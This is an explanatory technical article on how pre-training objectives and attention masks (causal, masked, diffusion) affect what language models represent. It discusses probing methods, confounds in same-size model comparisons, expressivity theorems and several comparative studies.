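# How pre-training objectives and architecture change what language models represent, and why same-size comparisons can mislead

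## Model families, pre-training objectives and probes

A language model is a neural network that computes probabilities for pieces of text, such as the next word or a missing word. Developers first train it on a very large body of unlabelled text, a stage called pre-training. The pre-training objective is the prediction task used in this stage, together with the formula that scores the predictions. The model's architecture is the layout of its computation, including which parts of a text can influence how it processes each word. Google's BERT, from 2018, learned by predicting missing words, while OpenAI's GPT models and nearly all current chat assistants learn by predicting the next word.

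Whatever its pre-training objective, a language model turns each word into a long list of numbers as it computes its prediction. Researchers want to know what these numbers record about grammar and meaning, and whether that depends on the objective and the architecture. They usually use a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as part of speech from the numbers alone. Two models rarely differ in only one respect, so when their probe results differ, it is hard to tell which difference between the models caused this.

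### Tokens, layers and vectors

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. It keeps common words whole, splits rarer ones into pieces, and treats punctuation marks as separate tokens. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. If each word is one token, the sentence "The bank flooded last night" has five tokens.

The model gives each token a starting vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and its position (768 numbers in the smaller of the two main BERT models). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in that same model. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which a layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. A small network called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector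 that came in, so that, in the account of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the vector h after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

After the twelfth layer, the vector for "bank" is its starting vector plus everything the twelve layers have added. Information added by an early layer can still be in the final vector even if no later layer used it.

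A representation is the vector a model computes for a token at a given layer, or a summary of such vectors for a whole sentence. The smaller BERT computes thirteen vectors for "bank", including the input embedding, so a statement about "the representation of bank" is incomplete without the layer.

### What each position can draw on

Attention computes the output at position i as a weighted average over positions, yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ, with weights that the model computes for each text. An attention mask sets some of these weights to zero. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper on Google's T5 model, distinguishes three masks. A bidirectional mask ("fully visible" in the paper) lets every position use every other. A causal mask sets wᵢⱼ to zero wherever j is greater than i, so each position uses only itself and earlier positions. A prefix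 mask is bidirectional over the opening text, such as a question, and causal after that.

Under a causal mask, the vector for "bank" depends only on "The bank" at every layer, so it is identical in "The bank raised its rates". Under a bidirectional mask, "flooded" can influence the vector for "bank" from the first layer on, so the riverbank and the lender can end up with different vectors. The last token, "night", draws on all five words under either mask.

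An encoder is a stack of layers with bidirectional attention, and a decoder is a stack with causal attention. In an encoder-decoder, the encoder processes an input text and the decoder produces an output text token by token. At each step, the decoder draws on its own earlier tokens and, through an additional attention step, on all the encoder's vectors. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists BERT and RoBERTa as encoders, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 as decoders, and T5 and BART as encoder-decoders. State-space models such as Mamba carry the context forward in a recurrent state of fixed size instead of attending to all earlier tokens.

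The family names are used inconsistently. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes LLaDA as "effectively encoder-only" in the text but lists it as decoder-only in a table. Classifying a model by its attention mask is safer. The mask is easy to change because it contains no trained weights. For *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025), researchers took Google's Gemma models, which had been trained with a causal mask, and trained them further on labelled tasks using either causal or bidirectional attention.

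### The two main objectives on one sentence

Causal language modelling (CLM) is the task of predicting each token from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss, which for a text of T tokens is

L(CLM) = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to T.

Here p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually occurs. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.61.

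Masked language modelling (MLM) hides a random set of positions, M, behind a mask symbol. The model predicts the hidden tokens from everything that remains, on both sides:

L(MLM) = − Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | the text with all positions in M hidden), with i running over M only.

*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2025) presents the two losses side by side in this form, the first with a causal mask and the second with a bidirectional one. If MLM hides positions 2 and 4 of the example, the two tasks are as follows.

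| Position | Token | Context for the prediction under CLM | Context for the prediction under MLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | a start symbol only | no prediction |
| 2 | bank | The | The ___ flooded ___ night |
| 3 | flooded | The bank | no prediction |
| 4 | last | The bank flooded | The ___ flooded ___ night |
| 5 | night | The bank flooded last | no prediction |

The CLM loss is the sum of five terms, one for each row. The MLM loss has two:

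− log p(bank | The ___ flooded ___ night) − log p(last | The ___ flooded ___ night).

A model that gave "bank" a probability of 0.25 and "last" a probability of 0.5 would have a total loss of 1.39 + 0.69 = 2.08. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, point out that MLM predicts the two words independently, although they may well depend on each other.

A model with bidirectional attention has to be trained with some words hidden, because if "bank" were in its input, it could copy it. Researchers choose how much to hide. Devlin and colleagues selected 15 per cent of tokens, less than one word in a five-word sentence. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried rates from 20 to 50 per cent. The table shows two words hidden in five, the average at a rate of 40 per cent. The mask symbol never occurs in the texts people later give the model, so Devlin and colleagues put it in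 only 80 per cent of the selected positions. They put a random token in another 10 per cent and left the remaining 10 per cent unchanged.

The objectives also differ in which vector the model uses for each prediction. A causal model predicts the next token, "flooded", from the final vector at "bank", while a masked model predicts the token at position 2 from the vector at that same position.

### Denoising, translation and diffusion

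Encoder-decoders are usually trained by denoising, which means reconstructing a text from a corrupted copy. In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) deleted tokens, shuffled sentences and replaced spans of text with a single mask symbol. With span masking, the encoder might receive "The ___ night" without being told how many words are missing, and the decoder would have to write the full five-word text from left to right, including "The" and "night". In T5's standard version of the task, the decoder writes only the missing words.

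Translation can also serve as a pre-training objective, given enough sentences paired with their translations. In *A Comparison of Language Modeling and Translation as Multilingual Pretraining Objectives*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2024) trained an encoder-decoder to translate and a causal model to produce a sentence followed by its translation.

Masked diffusion is close to MLM with a variable masking rate. For each training text, the procedure draws a random rate t between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability t, and divides the loss on the hidden tokens by t. On average, this hides one word of the example at t = 0.2 and four words at t = 0.8. Because training covers every degree of masking, the model can also generate text. LLaDA, the subject of *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), starts with a sequence of only mask symbols and fills it in over several steps. According to Kuleshov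 and colleagues, Google's Gemma Diffusion learned to repair texts in which random tokens, instead of masks, had replaced the original ones, and it joins an encoder to a light decoder.

Losses measured on different pre-training tasks cannot be compared. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained a causal model and a masked diffusion model on the same children's stories and reached best validation losses of 1.589 and 3.412, respectively. Vicentino warns that the losses cannot be used to rank the models, because predicting the next word and restoring hidden words are different problems. To compare what the models have learned, researchers need a test that is the same for both, such as a probe.

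### How a probe works

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, separates the ingredients: an original model and the data it was trained on, a second classifier (the probe), and a labelled dataset for that probe. Suppose the property is part of speech. The researcher first freezes the model, so that none of its weights can change. The model then processes the labelled sentences, and the researcher stores the vector of each token at one chosen layer, together with its label. The vector for "bank" goes with "noun", the vector for "flooded" with "verb". A classifier learns to predict the label from the vector. In the simplest and commonest case it is linear:

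predicted probabilities = softmax(W·h + b),

where h is the stored vector, W and b are the only numbers that training adjusts, and softmax is a function that turns scores into probabilities. For 17 parts of speech and vectors of 768 numbers, that makes 13,073 adjustable numbers, against some 110 million in the smaller BERT. In the last step the researcher measures the probe's accuracy on new sentences, since on the old ones it might have memorised the answers.

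To probe for a property of a whole sentence, such as its sentiment, the researcher also needs a readout, a rule that determines which vector the probe receives. That vector may be the average of all the token vectors, the vector of one token, or the vector of a special sentence token. The same readout can favor one model over another. In a decoder, the first token's vector contains nothing about the rest of the sentence. In BERT, the first token is a special sentence token whose vector draws on the whole sentence, but Devlin and colleagues note that this vector is not a meaningful representation of the sentence without further training.

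Fine-tuning trains the classifier and the model's own weights together on a labelled task. Continued pre-training also changes the weights, but it uses a pre-training objective, which need not be the original one. A fine-tuned model's score reflects both what pre-training left in the vectors and how readily the weights adapt. When Li and colleagues probed their masked model for English parts of speech, accuracy was 37.9 per cent. Fine-tuning the same model on the same task raised it to 96.0 per cent. The ranking of objectives also changed. Among their models with a single stack of layers, the causal one did best on most probing tests, but after fine-tuning the masked one generally came first on three of the four tasks.

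A successful probe shows that information about the property is available in the vectors, but not that the model uses it. The probe is trained separately from the model, and the procedure doesn't check whether any later layer uses what the probe found. Barez and colleagues note that a probe may detect information left over from earlier processing, or something that only correlates with the property. For example, word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe for part of speech might score well by detecting frequency. Belinkov cites an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who built training data in which some property had the same value in every example, so that recording it could not help the model with its task. They found that a probe could still learn to predict the property from the model's vectors.

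Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention. One method removes the direction w that a linear probe relies on from every vector, replacing h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, and then measures how much worse the model performs. Belinkov reports that Elazar and colleagues did this repeatedly for parts of speech and syntactic relations, and found that high probe accuracy did not necessarily go with a large loss of performance. If performance does not drop, the model may still have used the information and have a second copy elsewhere.

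A probe's failure is even harder to interpret. Low accuracy may mean that the property is absent, or that it is present in a form too complicated for a linear classifier. Either explanation is consistent with the masked model's 37.9 per cent accuracy. Its 96.0 per cent accuracy after fine-tuning doesn't settle the question, because fine-tuning may have created the missing property. Some controls separate what the probe has learned from what the vectors contain, and they matter most when two models score close together.

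### From a difference to its cause

Probes give direct evidence about whether two models that differ in objective or architecture also differ in their representations. Whether researchers can attribute any such difference to the objective or architecture depends mostly on how they obtained the two models.

Chance is one rival explanation. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models. Pre-training seeds and probe seeds are easy to confuse. Li and colleagues repeated every probing and fine-tuning run with five seeds but pre-trained each model only once because of the cost. Their margins of error therefore measure how much the result depends on the training of the classifier, not how much a second masked model would have differed from the first.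 They call their evidence tentative for this reason.

The choice of test data can also mislead. Researchers who probe twelve layers and report only the best one have in effect fitted the result to the sentences they used to choose it. A held-out dataset is one they did not use to train the probe or to choose its layer or settings.

A confound is a second difference between two models that could explain a result credited to the first difference. BERT and GPT are the classic case. Devlin and colleagues made the smaller BERT the same size as OpenAI's first GPT "for comparison purposes", and on a standard collection of language tasks BERT averaged 79.6 after fine-tuning, against 75.1 for GPT. They describe the two architectures as nearly identical apart from the attention mask. But BERT also had a different pre-training objective and an additional task of judging whether one sentence follows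 another, and its training data included all of English Wikipedia, while GPT's contained only books. Any of these differences might account for the 4.5 points, even though the models are the same size.

Confounds remain even in experiments designed to remove them. Vicentino trained a causal model and a diffusion model with the same data, number of steps, optimizer and hardware. The models still differed in their masks and objectives, and the diffusion model had an extra component indicating how much of the text was hidden. It also had 162.7 million parameters (adjustable weights), compared with the causal model's 123.6 million. Vicentino nevertheless presents the way of generating text as the only remaining variable. The causal model reached its best loss at step 14,000, while the diffusion model was still improving at step 20,000. Vicentino leaves open whether this difference comes from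 the method or the diffusion model's larger size. Because each model was trained with only one seed, it could also be due to chance.

Belinkov concludes that when models are trained on different data, results from them apply only to those trained models, not to their architectures in general. The remedy is to train different architectures on the same data, but Belinkov noted in 2021 that such experiments were lacking. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues faced the same problem in 2025. Decoders converted into encoders had begun to beat traditional encoders, but they were also much larger and had trained on far more text, so nobody could tell whether causal pre-training explained the improvement.

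## What an objective and an attention mask should change: theory and an early test

Some differences between causal and bidirectional models follow from the attention mask, regardless of the training data, objective or seed. In a causal model, the vector at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026). The vector at "The" is therefore the same whether the sentence begins "The key" or "The keys".

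A probe that receives identical vectors must make identical predictions. If half of the test sentences have a singular subject, a probe for the subject's number at "The" will be right 50 per cent of the time, even with a larger model or a more complicated probe. A bidirectional mask lets "key" or "keys" influence the vector at "The", but whether the noun does so depends on what the model has learned.

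In *Spying on your neighbors*, Klafka and Ettinger (2020) tested this on five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge". For each property, they generated 4,000 training and 1,000 test sentences and trained a separate probe for each word position. The number task used only past-tense verbs, because "questions" would have revealed a singular subject. With GPT's final layer, the probes for the subject's number performed at chance on the opening "The" and nearly perfectly from the subject noun onward. With BERT's final layer, the probes did well on all five words, including the opening "The".

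The mask does not explain other results from the same experiment. BERT's vectors revealed the subject's gender almost perfectly at the subject noun but only about 75 per cent of the time elsewhere, although the mask lets that information reach every position. GPT's vector at the object noun held more information about the subject, several words back, than about the object noun itself. The mask cannot explain that, because every position can draw on its own word. Klafka and Ettinger decline to draw strong causal conclusions, and BERT and GPT also differed in many other ways. Only GPT's chance-level results to the left of the noun can be attributed to the mask without such caution.

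### Why the mask limits positions and not the whole model

The last position of a causal model draws on the entire text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different texts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token of a causal transformer. Their proof treats the squared distance between the two vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that separate the two texts. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of giving both texts the same vector, and they show that gradient descent preserves this property for any finite number of steps.

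The theorem requires smooth activation functions and starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution. It can fail if two vocabulary items have the same starting vector, or if quantization rounds the numbers to a coarse grid. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models.

They also used the causal mask to recover texts from the vectors. The vector at position 1 depends only on the first token, so their algorithm tries vocabulary items until one, say "The", reproduces that vector. With "The" fixed, it tries items for position 2 until "keys" matches, and so on to the end. The algorithm needs the vectors at every position. Recovering the text from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

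The theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will work. Two vectors can differ by a tiny amount, but a linear probe for grammatical number needs the singular sentences on one side of a boundary and the plural ones on the other. In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) used the last token's vector from Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter causal model, to judge which of two sentences was closer in meaning to a third. The vector did well until they appended one random token to each sentence, and then it did poorly.

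Averaging over all tokens avoids this fragility but brings back the problem at "The". Springer and colleagues compare "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" with "She loves summer for the warm evenings". The first three vectors are identical in the two sentences, so the average makes them look more alike than they are. They therefore enter the sentence twice and average over the second copy only, where even the vector for "She" can carry information from the whole first copy. Without any further training, this raised Mistral-7B's average score on a collection of embedding tasks by nearly 10 points, so the model could already compute information that the usual readout misses.

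Repetition also gives the model more computation per word, so the gain may not come from the later context alone. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) reports that in tasks with one label per token, performance improved with each additional copy. A second copy already makes the full sentence available, and the paper hypothesizes that further copies help by adding processing capacity.

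### Simulating one mask with the other

The repetition trick has an exact counterpart. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that a causal transformer can reproduce the output of any bidirectional one with the same number of layers, if it receives enough blank tokens after the text. For a text of n tokens and a model with L layers, the construction uses L blocks of n blanks. In layer 1, the first block attends to the original text. In layer 2, the second block attends to the first, and so on. The causal mask allows this because each block lies entirely to the right of the one it attends to. The last block then holds the bidirectional model's final vectors.

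The reverse simulation needs more computation. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) gives each word its own block. For "The bank flooded last night", block 3 contains only "The bank flooded", so full attention inside it gives "flooded" exactly what causal attention would have. But "The" in block 3 also attends to "flooded", which causal attention doesn't allow, so after every simulated layer an extra layer replaces it with the version of "The" from block 1.

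| Model to reproduce | Model that reproduces it | Layers needed | Blank tokens for n words | Example: 12 layers, 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional, L layers | Causal | L | L × n | 12 layers, 60 blanks |
| Causal, L layers | Bidirectional | 2L + 1 | n × (n − 1) | 25 layers, 20 blanks |

For a text of 1,000 words the two counts are 12,000 and 999,000. Svete and Sabharwal think their construction could perhaps be improved.

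Merrill and Sabharwal's proof assumes an idealised attention that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions. But Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) proved in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that ordinary softmax attention can reproduce the idealised kind exactly, provided that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text length and that the model's parameters may differ from one length to another. It is not known whether one fixed set of parameters can do this for all lengths.

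Without blank tokens, the two masks let models of equal size compute different sets of functions. In *ENTP*, Ewer, Chae and colleagues (2024) had encoders predict the next token by recomputing every vector whenever a word arrives. With one layer, this makes no difference, because the last position attends to the same starting vectors either way. With two layers, the encoder's vector at "The" changes when "keys" arrives, and the last position then uses the changed vector. They proved that, for any size with at least two layers, some decoder computes a function that no encoder of that size reproduces exactly, and some encoder computes one that no decoder with distinct position vectors reproduces. They note that the proofs allow arbitrary real-valued inputs instead of a finite vocabulary and do not rule out close approximation.

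All of these results are about whether suitable weights exist, and ordinary training may never produce them. Researchers who probe a causal model don't normally add blank tokens, so the limit at "The" still applies in their experiments.

### What predicting a token determines

The mask fixes what a vector can depend on. Which of the available information ends up in the vector is a matter for the objective, and here the theory is less complete. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, starts from the last step of the model, which turns a context vector Θ into probabilities:

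p̂(v | context) = exp(Eᵥ·Θ) / Σᵤ exp(Eᵤ·Θ).

Eᵥ is a learned vector for vocabulary item v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The context can be the preceding tokens, as in CLM, or the visible tokens on both sides, as in MLM. If the predictions are accurate, Θ and the vectors E together determine how likely each word is in that context.

Under CLM, the final vector at the second position therefore has to encode which words can follow "The bank", while under MLM it has to encode which words fit "The ___ flooded last night". The theory gives no reason to expect the two vectors to be similar.

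Even for a single objective, different vectors can give the same predictions. For any invertible matrix A, replacing Θ by AΘ and each Eᵥ by (A⁻¹)ᵀEᵥ leaves every prediction unchanged. An unrestricted linear probe would do equally well on both versions, because its weights W can be replaced by WA⁻¹. But distances between vectors can change, and so can the results of a probe trained with a penalty on large weights.

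Wang's main theorem concerns the vectors E. Let H be the Hellinger distance between the contexts of two tokens, which is 0 if they occur in exactly the same contexts with the same probabilities and 1 if their contexts never overlap. Let d be the ordinary distance between their vectors. Then

√(1 − exp(−b²d²/8)) − √(ε/p) ≤ H ≤ √(1 − exp(−B²d²/8)) + √(ε/p).

Here ε is the average prediction error (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between true and predicted probabilities), and p is the frequency of the rarer token. The constants b and B come from an assumption that a certain function of the model is neither too flat nor too sharply curved. With zero error, two tokens get the same vector if and only if they occur in the same contexts.

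Since H never exceeds 1, the bound gives no information once ε is larger than p, so for a word that makes up one token in 10,000, the prediction error has to be below 0.0001. Wang's simulation, with a vocabulary of 48 tokens, doesn't meet this condition for a token of average frequency (about 0.02), because the reported errors ran from about 0.07 to 0.14. The geometry still appeared, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between the distances separating groups of learned vectors and the differences between their contexts.

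Wang uses similar reasoning to derive an error bound for a linear probe. In "traveled to Jordan", the context makes other place names likely too, and if place names have similar vectors, a linear probe can detect "location" from Θ. The bound is worse when prediction error is higher, when tokens of the same class have scattered vectors, when the likely words don't reveal the label, and when there are few labelled examples. But Wang's Θ comes from a context that excludes the target token. In most probing experiments, the researcher enters the complete sentence, including "bank", and reads the vector at that word. The theorem does not cover this case for a masked model.

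The theory has two other gaps that matter for comparing models. It describes the final vector, and its results on depth concern how closely repeated layers can approximate that vector, so it does not predict whether part of speech is easiest to read at layer 3 or layer 9. Wang also works mostly with the true probabilities of the text, as if data were unlimited, which the paper calls an idealisation. Finite data and imperfect training enter only through ε. Two objectives may reach different errors on the same texts, for instance because MLM computes its loss on some tokens and CLM on all of them, but the theory does not predict how large the difference will be.

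### One Transformer trained on three tasks

Seven years earlier, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) had studied what happens between the first layer and the last in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They trained a six-layer Transformer with vectors of 512 numbers separately on translation, CLM and MLM, using the same training data, layer design and starting weights for each task. The main models learned from 5.8 million English–German sentence pairs, but the two language models received only the English side. They found the same patterns when they repeated the experiment with other starting weights, with English–French data and with between 2.5 and 38 million sentence pairs.

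They did not use probes for labelled properties. They first estimated the mutual information between a token's identity x and its vector at each layer, which measures how much the vector reduces uncertainty about the token. Since this is hard to compute for 512 continuous numbers, they took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted the vectors into 10,000 clusters, and used the cluster c in place of the vector:

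I(x; c) = Σ p(x, c) log [ p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c)) ].

If each cluster contains only one word, the cluster is enough to identify the word. The more a layer mixes different words in the same clusters, the lower the value.

To measure context, they took 1,000 occurrences of each of 100 words and found the nearest vectors to each occurrence at every layer. They then counted how often these neighbours shared a property with the original, such as the preceding word, the following word or the CCG supertag, a grammatical label that records what a word combines with on its left and right. Because the label covers both sides, it let them separate past from future context. The counts changed from layer to layer in a different way for each of the three tasks.

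| Task | Attention in the stack studied | Information about the current token, from bottom to top | Information about context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | bidirectional | falls slowly | word position still noticeable at the last layer |
| CLM | causal | falls steadily | left context fades, information about the next token grows |
| MLM | bidirectional | falls, then recovers in the top two layers | adjacent words matter most at layer 2, less after that |

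Voita and colleagues explain the paths with the information bottleneck, the principle that a good representation keeps as much information as possible about the output Y and as little as possible about the input X. Formally, it maximises I(representation; Y) − λ·I(representation; X) for some weight λ. For CLM, Y is the next token, so the upper layers can drop information about the current one. For MLM, Y is the original token at the same position. The input token there may be hidden or wrong, so the lower layers gather context and the upper layers use it to rebuild the original. In translation, the encoder's vectors don't predict anything directly, and they must retain which words the sentence contained because the decoder uses that information.

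This is an interpretation, because none of the three losses penalizes information about the input. In a causal model that meets the conditions of Nikolaou and colleagues, different texts always keep different vectors, so strictly speaking no information is lost, but less of it can remain after the vectors are sorted into 10,000 clusters. Voita and colleagues were also wary of their estimates and checked them with the nearest-neighbour method, which gave a very similar curve for token identity.

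They then compared the models directly, using a measure based on canonical correlation analysis that treats two sets of vectors as identical if one is a linear transformation of the other. This measure suits the problem because the prediction task leaves the choice of A open. Models trained on different tasks differed far more than models that differed only in their starting weights, so the three paths are unlikely to be due to chance. The translation and MLM vectors were closer to each other than either was to the CLM vectors.

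CLM and MLM differed in both their masks and their targets, so the contrast between them cannot be attributed to either alone. Later experiments were needed to separate the two. Comparing translation with MLM is more informative because both used bidirectional attention. Only MLM showed the late recovery of the token, so the mask cannot explain that difference. This comparison still doesn't isolate the objective, because the translation model also had a decoder and German text to learn from, and the masked model trained for a million steps while the others stopped when they had converged.

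A follow-up experiment came closer to isolating a single factor. Rare words had an extreme influence on other words' vectors in the first layer of the translation model and in all layers of the causal one, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. Voita and colleagues suspected that MLM's corrupted inputs train a model not to rely on a word before using the context to confirm it. When they retrained the translation and causal models with 10 per cent of input tokens replaced at random, the extreme influence disappeared, so that part of the difference came from the corrupted input and not from predicting a hidden word.

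The experiment supports the prediction that a model's top-layer vectors reflect what it is trained to predict. Voita and colleagues also suggest that MLM is the better pre-training objective because a causal model's vectors represent neither the current token nor the future well. The experiment gives this suggestion less support. They did not test it on any downstream task, and it is hard to reconcile with later probing by Li and colleagues, in which the causal model did best on most tests.

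The models were tiny by current standards, and the study now matters mainly for its design and its warning about comparing top layers. Later researchers also trained models on the same text with different prediction tasks, but they usually added labelled tests, which this study lacked. At the top layers, a causal model's vectors are shaped to predict the next word, while a masked model's are shaped to restore the current one. A part-of-speech probe could therefore score higher on the masked model there even if the causal model encodes part of speech just as well a few layers down. This is one reason later surveys looked for the best layer of each model.

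## Comparisons of released models

Researchers can study objectives and architectures with the least compute by downloading finished models and running the same measurements on each. *Large Language Diffusion Models* reports that training LLaDA 8B took 130,000 hours of GPU time. Testing it on seven benchmarks took about six hours on one GPU, according to *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu, 2026).

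Researchers can study released models that they could not afford to train, and can compare many at once (one survey covers the layers of 25 models). But developers choose a model's objective, attention mask, data, tokenizer and size together, usually to get the best model they can, and have little reason to vary one while holding the others fixed. Comparisons of released models are therefore observational. They can show that two models differ, and a single exception can refute a general claim. To attribute a difference to the objective, though, researchers would have to rule out every confound.

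### Twenty-nine models from eight families

*Life after BERT* (Lialin, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) compared 29 models from eight families that differed in nearly every respect. The largest model had 2.8 billion parameters. The study is now mostly of historical interest, but few other studies have covered so many kinds of pre-training objective.

| Family | Type | Pre-training task | Text | Tokenizer | Vocabulary |
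|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | encoder | MLM, next-sentence task | 16 GB | WordPiece | 30,522 |
| RoBERTa | encoder | MLM | 160 GB | BPE | 50,265 |
| DistilBERT | encoder | imitating BERT's predictions | 16 GB | WordPiece | 30,522 |
| ALBERT | encoder | MLM, sentence-order task | 16 GB | SentencePiece | 30,000 |
| UniLM | one stack, several masks | MLM, CLM and others | 16 GB | WordPiece | 28,996 |
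| GPT-2 | decoder | CLM | 40 GB | BPE | 50,257 |
| BART | encoder-decoder | denoising, full text as output | 160 GB | BPE | 50,265 |
| T5 | encoder-decoder | denoising, missing spans as output | 750 GB | SentencePiece | 32,128 |

No two families of released models differ only in their pre-training objective. BERT and RoBERTa come closest, but RoBERTa was trained on ten times as much text, with a larger vocabulary and batches eight times the size, and without the next-sentence task.

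Most of the tests came from oLMpics, a collection of eight small reasoning tasks. In the age task, the model chooses between "younger" and "older" for the blank in "A 41 year old is ___ than a 42 year old". For masked models, Lialin and colleagues checked which of the two words had the higher probability at the blank. Causal models such as GPT-2 cannot use the words after the blank, so they were scored differently. The researchers computed the probability of the whole sentence with each word in place and chose the more likely version.

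| Model, without fine-tuning | Comparing ages | Comparing sizes of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest answer | 50.6 | 50.6 |
| BERT-large | 50.6 | 52.4 |
| BERT-large, whole-word masking | 76.6 | 55.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 98.6 | 87.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| BART-large | 86.0 | 50.8 |
| T5-XL | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| T5 v1.1-XL | 49.4 | 49.4 |

Lialin and colleagues concluded that architecture, directionality (the attention mask), dataset size and objective do not predict a model's linguistic capabilities. The two T5 models are their best evidence. Both are encoder-decoders that learned to restore missing spans, yet one answered every age question correctly and the other did no better than guessing. They differ in training data, activation function, dropout and some details of layer shape. Nor does the amount of text explain RoBERTa's success, because BART had the same text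 and stayed near chance on object sizes. (BART's age score is no help either way: the main results give 86.0 and the appendix gives 49.4 for the same test.)

So the broad type of a model was a poor guide to its score, but the objective may still have had an effect. Suppose bidirectional attention raised scores on some task by 20 points and a small training set lowered them by 20. A bidirectional family with little data would then score the same as a causal family with plenty, and neither effect would be visible. Separating the effects requires several families for each combination of attention type and amount of training data. Here the only purely causal models were four sizes of GPT-2 and one reimplementation, GPT-Neo. Models from the same family share most of their design, so the 29 models are closer to eight independent cases, which differ from each other in almost as many ways as there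 are cases.

Ordinary MLM can hide one piece of a split word and leave the rest visible, which makes the missing piece easy to guess. Whole-word masking hides all the pieces together. Lialin and colleagues found that BERT-large scored 26 points higher on ages with whole-word masking, which suggests that the prediction task has an effect. They propose that such details of masking or optimization might matter more than the general approach to pre-training. But masking is part of the training objective, so it is misleading to summarize their findings as "the objective does not matter".

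Lialin and colleagues also correlated model size with accuracy within three families, but some of these correlations are based on too few models to support any conclusion. For T5, they report a perfect rank correlation on most tasks, with a p-value of about one in a million. Four models can be ranked in only 24 orders, so a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24, far more often than that p-value implies. They fairly call these correlations anecdotal in a footnote.

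All of these tests also measure a model's output, not its vectors. BERT-large scored at chance on the age task but reached 98.8 per cent after fine-tuning on it. Fine-tuning may have supplied the missing information or only made existing information usable, as with Li and colleagues' masked model.

Results also depend heavily on how researchers pose and score the question. For a second group of tests, Lialin and colleagues used sentences from psycholinguistic experiments in which the missing word always comes last. This is fairer to causal models, because every model then has the same context. In one item, Justin puts a second house on Park Place, and the model has to name the game that he and his sister play. When the researchers counted an answer as correct if the right word was among the model's top five, RoBERTa-large scored 82.4 per cent and BERT-large 52.9. When they checked only whether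 the right word had a higher probability than a few listed wrong ones, the ranking reversed, with BERT-large at 79.4 per cent and RoBERTa-large at 29.4. Leaving off the full stop at the end of the sentence cut BERT-large's top-five score from 52.9 to 3 per cent.

### A diffusion model, a causal model and a model with both histories

Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, avoided these problems with outputs by measuring the vectors directly. ("AR", for autoregressive, means that a model generates each token from the ones before it.) They compared only three models: LLaDA-8B, which learned by masked diffusion from the start; Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary causal model; and Dream-7B, which its developers started from a copy of Qwen2.5-7B and trained further by masked diffusion. The token counts below come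 from Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*.

| | LLaDA-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | masked diffusion | CLM | CLM, then masked diffusion |
| Attention | bidirectional | causal | causal, then bidirectional |
| Layers | 32 | 28 | 28 |
| Training tokens | 2.3 trillion | 18 trillion | 18 trillion + 0.6 trillion |

For each token, Goel and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between its vectors at neighbouring layers:

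cos(h(ℓ), h(ℓ+1)) = h(ℓ)·h(ℓ+1) / (‖h(ℓ)‖ ‖h(ℓ+1)‖).

The cosine between the vectors before and after a layer is 1 if the layer left the direction unchanged and 0 if the two vectors are perpendicular. A high cosine means the layer's addition was small or pointed the same way as the original vector. Even at a cosine of 0.95, the layer may have added a perpendicular component about a third as long as the original vector.

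In LLaDA, the similarity stayed above 0.95 from layer 1 to layer 13, then declined and was lowest in layers 24 to 31. In Qwen and Dream, it dropped earlier, between layers 2 and 6, and the two models' curves stayed close together through the last layer.

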